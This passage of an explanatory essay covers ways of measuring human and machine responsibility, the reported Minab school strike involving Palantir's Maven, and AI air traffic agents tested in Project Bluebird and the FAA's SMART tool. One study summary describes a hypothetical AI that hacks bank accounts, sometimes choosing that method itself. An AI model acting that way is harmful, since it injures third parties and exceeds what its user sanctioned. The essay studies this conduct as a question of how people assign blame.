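An older measure rates how close one party's action came to deciding a single outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern illustrate it with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was *pivotal*, because changing it would have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote became pivotal. The degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party's action pivotal. Each supporter therefore has a responsibility of 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the other.

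If a weapon attacks only when the machine flags an object and a person approves, the machine and the person each have a responsibility of 1 for every attack, because either could have prevented it. If two officers must both veto an attack to stop it and neither does, each has a responsibility of 1/2. These values need not add up to a fixed total, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that they do not behave like probabilities at all.

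Pivotality is closer to how an investigator might think about one attack than the entropy share is. An operator who approved the attack without looking was pivotal, even though that operator's entropy share is 0. But a careful operator who approved the same attack was equally pivotal.

Chockler and Halpern add a measure of *blame* that accounts for what people knew. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) gives the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. Each has a blame of 1/10, because each had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot.

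Douer and Meyer think pivotality is of limited use to designers because it applies only to known events. They also think it fits poorly when a person and a machine influence each other's work rather than cast separate votes.

### Shapley values

*Shapley values* take account of whether decisions are right. They divide a team's result among its members by averaging what each member adds over all the orders in which the members could join. Suppose decisions are 50% accurate by guessing, 80% with the person alone, 90% with the machine alone and 92% with both. The team gains 42 percentage points over guessing.

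| Order of joining | Person adds | Machine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person, then machine | 30 | 12 |
| Machine, then person | 2 | 40 |
| Average | 16 | 26 |

The person's Shapley value is 16 points and the machine's is 26. The calculation requires the same three baselines as a test for synergy.

The table compares the Shapley value with the entropy share for several kinds of operator. In these examples, the machine alone is right 90% of the time and labels half of the objects as targets. Working alone, operators who examine the objects would be right 80% of the time, and those who don't would be right 50% of the time.

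| Operator | Entropy share | Shapley value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Examines every object and always agrees | 0 | 15 |
| Approves without looking | 0 | 0 |
| Examines every object and overrules 5%, always rightly | 0.29 | 17.5 |
| Examines every object and overrules 5%, always wrongly | 0.29 | 12.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | −20 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | −40 |

The Shapley value penalises the coin toss and distinguishes the careful operator from the careless one, but it can also overstate the person's contribution. The operator who is always wrong to overrule the machine still gets 12.5 points, although the team would do better without that operator, because half of the value comes from what the person could do without a machine. A designer who already has the machine and is deciding whether to add a person should look only at what the person adds to it, which is 2 points in the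 first example.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) criticise the use of Shapley values to assign blame. With Shapley values, whoever contributes more to a task may receive more of the blame when it goes wrong, which can seem unfair to a hard-working team member. They propose a different method for systems in which an AI refers uncertain cases to a person.

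The method compares each mistake with what would have happened if a person had made every decision. If the person would have got the case right, the mistake was *avoidable*, and the AI and the designer of its rule for referring cases are responsible. If the person would also have got it wrong, the mistake was *inevitable*. The person is responsible for an inevitable mistake if the AI referred the case to them, and the AI and the designer are responsible if it did not.

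This gives investigators a clear rule and draws attention to the designer, whom the two-party measures leave out. But it requires them to know how a person would have decided cases that no person saw. It is also odd to hold someone responsible for a mistake that the method classifies as inevitable.

### Vehicles and pedestrians

Votes and approvals involve a few distinct choices, but a moving vehicle can speed up, slow down or turn by any amount. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures responsibility by how much one party's movement reduces another's safe options.

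Suppose a robot makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian. The program calculates which of the pedestrian's possible changes in speed and direction would avoid a collision, then repeats the calculation for the move people would expect from the robot, such as continuing straight ahead. If 80% of the pedestrian's options would have been safe after the expected move and only 20% are safe after the U-turn, the robot's responsibility for the pedestrian's path is (80 − 20) ÷ 80 = 0.75. The number is negative if the robot leaves the pedestrian more safe options than the expected move would have.

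The method can identify a robot that forces people out of its way without hitting them, which a count of collisions would miss. But the result depends heavily on the expected move. If people expected the robot to turn there, its responsibility would be 0. George and colleagues also treat each party as a point with constant acceleration over a short period, so the method suits a near miss better than a long traffic jam.

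### Whom observers hold responsible

People who judge an accident rarely calculate the human share of responsibility. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated share with the opinions of five employees at an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, the control room operator starts a cleaning cycle. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly signals that a tank is empty, and the cleaning fluid ruins the milk.

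The alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the chance that the tank is empty is about 99.8%. Checking the tank costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while ruining a tank costs 5,040 shekels on average. Following a suspicious alert therefore has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. The best policy is always to follow the alert, so the operator's share is 0.

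The employees then read about an operator who followed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control room operator among them thought the person in the story had little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker held that person fully responsible.

Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, but the managers may have had a point. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts four hours. The supervisor said the operator could have called to ask. The calculation includes only two options, cleaning the tank or spending 15 minutes checking it. If a call takes a few seconds, always following the alert may no longer be the best policy, in which case the operator's share would no longer be 0.

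*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people judged mistakes by two-member teams that processed bank loans. Some teams had two people, and others had a person and an AI. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that person. The evidence suggests that they saw the AI as less free to act on its own.

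Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that how much people see a user or an AI as the cause of harm depends on which of them chose the method. Participants read about an AI that made money for a user by hacking bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user had each caused the losses.

| Who chose what | Human as cause | AI as cause |
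|---|---|---|
| Human chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 |
| Human chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI had been for the same action. When the story also included the AI's developer, participants held the user less responsible, but not the AI.

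Neither set of experiments settles how people would judge an operator who approves a machine's choice of target. The machine chooses the target, as the AI chose the hacking, but the operator knows about the choice and agrees to it. The loan studies suggest that an operator with a small calculated share could still receive much of the blame. Douer and Meyer use Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

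### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Forces using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Accounts of the cause differ. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. According to The Next Web (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part,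 if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These accounts could all be true. The software may have worked as designed but with old information, and people may have approved the result because they trusted it. Amodei's statement is about authority, but as the weapon example shows, a person can have the final decision on every target and still change very few of them.

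The pace of the strikes isn't enough to calculate the human share either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One person approving them all could hardly have checked any, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each. Planners may also have chosen some of the targets long before the war. An investigator would need to know how many people reviewed each target, for how long and at what stage.

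To calculate the average human share, the investigator would also need the software's recommendations and the people's decisions, including those for places the software did not recommend. A list of only the recommended targets is not enough, even if it shows which ones people refused. Every target on it would be labeled "recommended", so the label could not help predict the outcome, and the formula would give a human share of 1 whether people had refused 2% of the targets or 40%.

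An average would still not explain what happened at Minab. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge that nobody can calculate the entropy share for a single event, and propose two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. The other rates how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew at the time.

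In one example, a system flags an object as a target. Given the system's error rates, the flag alone implies a 72% chance that the object is a target. The operator's observation alone implies a 1% chance, and the two together imply 8%. The combined estimate is much closer to the operator's, so the operator's share of the information is 79%. The operator rejects the flag, but the object turns out to be a target. The decision still gets the full score for reasonableness because it was the best choice given the evidence.

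To apply these measures to Minab, an investigator would need a record of what the software displayed about the site, how often such displays were wrong, and what the people who approved the strike knew from other sources. The investigator would also need the values those people were supposed to assign to hitting a military target and to killing civilians. If there were warnings, the investigator would need to know who received them and whether they arrived before the approval.

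If the software and the people relied on the same outdated record, the measure of information would be undefined. The software, the person and both together would produce identical estimates, so the formula would give 0 ÷ 0. The important decisions would have been made earlier, by whoever maintained the record or failed to update it. Shapley values could include those people, but dividing the result among a database team, the software, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would require estimating how well each of the 32 possible combinations would have performed.

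It may be more practical to find out when someone last updated the record for the site, and whether anyone involved in the approval could have seen newer images. If they could, a more careful check might have saved the children. If everyone had only the old record, another person checking it would probably have approved the strike too.

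## AI agents in air traffic control: testing the machine's part

Air traffic researchers can replay the same half hour of simulated traffic with a person in control and then with a program, to see what changes. Project Bluebird uses simulated traffic to test *AI agents*, programs that monitor the aircraft and issue instructions by themselves. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, runs the project with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the University of Exeter.

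The partners have built BluebirdDT, a simulated copy of UK airspace in which different kinds of agent can control traffic. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe adapting the examination for trainee controllers at NATS and giving it to two agents. The tests took place in January and August 2025. Carvell and colleagues think decades of research on automating controllers' decisions have led to little practical use partly because researchers simplify the job to suit their software.

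### The trainees' examination

New controllers at NATS start with a five-month course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in fictional airspace. They speak to a person who plays the pilots and record their instructions on paper strips. Instructors grade the trainees on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and human factors.

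Developers can run their agents through copies of the training exercises as often as they like, but the examination exercises are secret. In the examination, an agent controls traffic in three 30-minute runs while an instructor watches. The instructor grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and explains the grades in a report. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assessor may excuse an isolated error but not a repeated one. There is no pass mark; an agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

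The safety standard requires trainees to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They must also *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe even if no others follow. Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 33,000 feet, and another at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 36,000 and will cross the first one's path in three minutes. If the second aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 3,000 feet above the first when they cross, but at 1,000 feet a minute they will be at the same height. A controller who clears it straight to 36,000 feet is relying on a fast climb or on having time to step in. Clearing it only to 32,000 feet until the two have passed is safe at either rate.

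Carvell and colleagues left out communication and human factors. The agents send text commands with fixed wording and can send several at once, while a controller has to speak to one crew at a time. Human factors includes a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes, and the researchers have yet to work out what it should mean for a machine. They also simplified coordination. The simulator presets the height at which each aircraft should leave the sector, and the agent has to achieve it without negotiating with the neighbouring sector's controller.

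These omissions are reasonable in a test of whether a program can keep aircraft apart, but they include much of what controllers need from each other. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the Zurich controller did not hear a crew's radio message, and controllers at neighbouring centres could not reach him by phone. An agent could get full marks on this test without being able to explain its plan, ask for help or notice that a colleague was overloaded.

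The researchers also checked that BluebirdDT moves aircraft the same way as the college's simulator, because a small difference could create or remove a conflict. They replayed the instructions from 46 trainee sessions and compared the flight paths. The average error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. In the worst of the three exercises, about 8% of aircraft exceeded the limits of 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, and the researchers checked those aircraft individually.

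### Hawk and Falcon

The first agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers, instructors' comments and training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to cruising height sooner. If two aircraft need to swap heights, for example, Hawk can turn them away from each other so that one can climb while the other descends.

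Falcon, the second agent, develops plans by trial and selection instead of drawing on a library of techniques. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points, each with a height. An algorithm varies the plans at random, scores them, and shifts the next batch towards those that scored best. It looks for plans that are safe, get every aircraft to its agreed exit and waste as little distance as possible.

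The table shows whether the assessor found each agent satisfactory in the four competencies, according to Carvell and colleagues.

| Agent and test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed. Falcon did well on coordination because its designers required every plan to meet the exit conditions. Hawk got higher marks than Falcon for controlling in the first round because its techniques looked more like the ones instructors teach, but its marks were still too low to pass.

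Hawk's developers used the written reports to improve it. In January, three aircraft had missed their exit heights, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor also thought Hawk's plans were short-term. The developers gave exit heights a higher priority and changed the rules so that Hawk would find conflicts sooner and move aircraft into position early. In August, every aircraft reached its exit height.

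Some of that improvement may be specific to the examination. Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones twice. Its developers had also read detailed reports on the first attempt. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over.

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors commented that both kept the aircraft separated throughout. Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times, and Falcon also failed to ensure it in several situations. Both agents would have scored perfectly on a measure that counted only the times aircraft came too close.

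*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a third Bluebird agent, Mallard, that addresses this weakness. Before giving an instruction, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds and slow pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes in which the aircraft receive no further instructions, which is close to the trainees' definition of ensuring separation. If a plan fails, Mallard tries another from a list of strategies that controllers would recognise.

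Mallard has an easier problem than Hawk or Falcon because it assumes that aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided lanes. An agent that can turn an aircraft to any heading in five-degree steps has 72 choices, while Mallard chooses among a few lanes. The evidence for Mallard is also preliminary. It comes from walkthroughs with controllers and tests in simplified scenarios, and Mallard has not taken the examination.

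### Whether the graders agree

If instructors disagreed widely about the same run, an agent's grades would depend on who graded it. To check for this, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each one independently.

The average *Spearman correlation* between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two people ranked the same runs in an identical order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. *Kendall's W*, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Seven people grading at random would produce a W of about 0.14 on average. The two results are not independent evidence, because with seven graders an average correlation of 0.59 implies a W of about 0.65.

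This agreement is moderate. It is enough to separate good runs from poor ones, but one instructor's opinion could easily change a borderline grade. The assessor's review of all three reports reduces that risk. A correlation can't detect an instructor who is consistently harsh, but the researchers calculated another measure that can, and the results were similar.

Instructors agreed with each other about as closely when assessing agents as when assessing trainees, so they can apply the standard consistently to machines. But the standard may still be unfair to some machines, because instructors would also agree if they all marked down a safe route for looking strange.

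### Two ways to share a sector

An agent that passed its tests would still need a defined role in the control room. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe two possible arrangements in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*. In one, the agent controls the sector while a person supervises and intervenes if an action seems wrong. In the other, the person controls the sector and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations. The first is roughly level 6 or above on the ten-level scale, and the second is level 4 or 5.

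If the person is distracted, traffic keeps moving under the first arrangement but nobody is checking the agent, while under the second, aircraft may wait for instructions. Unlike CODA's three modes, neither arrangement includes a rule for changing the division of work as traffic rises. The first also requires the person to monitor, which Fitts's committee thought people did badly.

Procter and Rouncefield observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed them to find out what either arrangement would require. They found that controllers trust colleagues to different degrees and adjust how they work accordingly. Controllers leave more unsaid with an experienced colleague whose style they know, and use shortcuts that save time and fuel. With someone new, they state their intentions and work more formally. They can work with a newcomer in this way because they trust the training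 that qualified that person.

Controllers learn from experience and from each other when a tool is likely to be wrong, and then check it against another tool. They are trained never to rely on tools alone. They also watch how busy their colleagues are, so they know when to interrupt and when to adapt their own work to help.

An agent that passed the trainees' examination might earn some of the trust that controllers give a newly qualified colleague. But controllers build the rest of their trust by working with the same people for months, and a software update could change an agent's behaviour overnight. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that controllers will need to see enough of an agent's reasoning to judge its actions as they happen.

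The study supports this conclusion only indirectly, because it examined trust in people and existing tools, not in agents. The short paper also does not give the number of interviews or quote any of the controllers. It is more useful for listing what an agent would have to fit into than for predicting whether controllers would accept one.

Procter and Rouncefield also warn that controllers could lose their skills if they only supervised. UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. A company could meet that rule by switching the agent off for a few shifts a month. But the rule applies to people who normally do the job themselves, so 14 hours may not be enough for a supervisor who suddenly has to take over from a failed agent.

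### What a pass would leave untested

Carvell and colleagues hope the examination will help people and agents work together, because an agent that meets the same standards as a controller should be easier to understand. This is plausible, since Kent and colleagues note that optimising programs often produce safe routes that look erratic to controllers, which reduces trust and makes the instructions harder to give in standard radio phrases.

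But the examination grades only the agent, and a better agent does not always make a better team. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two agents each give 10,000 instructions under a controller's supervision.

| | Agent with familiar techniques | Agent with unusual routes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe instructions | 20 | 10 |
| Share the controller catches | 90% | 40% |
| Unsafe instructions that reach aircraft | 2 | 6 |

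The second agent makes half as many mistakes and would deserve the better safety grade, but the first makes a safer team with the controller because the controller can tell when it is wrong. The table doesn't count any good instructions that the controller wrongly blocks, and these could also be more common with unusual routes.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which human oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person notices a bad output and decides whether to overrule it. In *synergy*, the person relies on the machine only when it is right, so the pair can outperform either alone.

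Bluebird could test all three in its simulator. For handover, the agent could stop without warning 20 minutes into a run, and instructors could grade how well the supervising controller coped compared with one who had been in control from the start. For error detection, researchers could insert a few unsafe instructions. For synergy, the project already has graded runs by trainees and by agents, so it mainly lacks graded runs by pairs.

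Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The agent's speed could create this problem in the first arrangement. If an agent gave six instructions a minute, the supervisor would have ten seconds to judge each one while watching the rest of the sector. The current examination would not reveal this problem, because nobody has to keep up with the agent and the agent does not have to take turns on the radio.

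The examination also lasts only 90 minutes, so an agent that made a dangerous mistake once every ten hours on average would complete it without one about 86% of the time. Human trainees take the same examination, but only as an early stage of their training, and must later train and qualify on a specific sector before they can control it. Developers can partly make up for the short examination by running an agent through thousands of simulated hours, though they would need an automatic measure of safety that matches the instructors' judgement. Carvell and colleagues are working on such measures.

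### SMART: an AI planning tool in use in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already uses an AI tool for a different job. It began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. Air Space Intelligence, a software company, is developing the tool under a 12-year, $875 million contract that also covers a wider traffic management system.

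SMART looks for congestion before aircraft take off. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, it analyses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, then recommends routes and departure times. It updates its recommendations through the day. The FAA says in its contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), that staff currently have to gather this information from many screens and spreadsheets, and mostly react to bottlenecks instead of predicting them.

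Several people handle a recommendation before it affects a flight. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

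| | Bluebird's agents | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| What the software chooses | Turns and heights for individual aircraft | Routes and departure times |
| How far ahead it acts | Minutes | Hours or days |
| Who decides | The agent, in simulation only | Managers at local facilities |
| Published results | Instructors' grades | Flights rerouted, time and fuel saved |

SMART is therefore closest to the second of Procter and Rouncefield's arrangements, in which software recommends and people decide. Its users have much more time to think than a controller handling two converging aircraft. But its three sets of reviewers do not necessarily provide three separate checks. If the command centre and the local managers see only what the specialists send them, they may have no independent way to find a mistake in SMART's forecast.

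SMART can also change controllers' work without giving them any instructions. The FAA expects it to reduce their workload by preventing congestion, but the fact sheet also lists room for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis as a benefit. If airlines fill the space that SMART frees, controllers could handle as many aircraft as before, or more.

### Critics and early results

Washington's airspace was already under scrutiny because a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. Kavi and Demirjian (2026) reported in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* that the FAA planned to introduce the tool, SMART, at Washington's three airports first and expected to cover the whole country by 2028. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART until it had answered questions about safety evaluations,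 staff training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards the tool would have to meet before going nationwide.

On 10 November, 50 days after SMART's launch, the FAA announced that it was expanding it to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. A 90-day evaluation that started at launch would have had 40 days left. Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

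Other critics doubt how much SMART can achieve. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports criticism that SMART won't solve bigger problems with air traffic control. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) describes doubts that technology used by airline dispatchers, who plan one company's flights, can handle all US airspace. A manager at Alaska Airlines said it took a while to convince dispatchers there that the software was an aid that would not "run rogue".

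Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had been sceptical of the tool, felt better about some of his worries after talking to the head of the FAA.

The published results are limited. The FAA said that by 10 November SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, with total savings of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. These figures don't measure safety or controllers' workload. They also don't show how many of the flights human planners would have rerouted anyway, or whether the changes delayed other aircraft.

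To estimate how much the managers contribute, the FAA would have to publish how many recommendations they received, how many they rejected and whether the rejections were right. Estimating SMART's contribution would require a comparison with similar traffic managed without the tool, which most of the country could have provided during the first 50 days. Now that every en route centre has SMART, the FAA would have to compare results with earlier months, when the weather and traffic were different, or withhold the recommendations on randomly chosen days.
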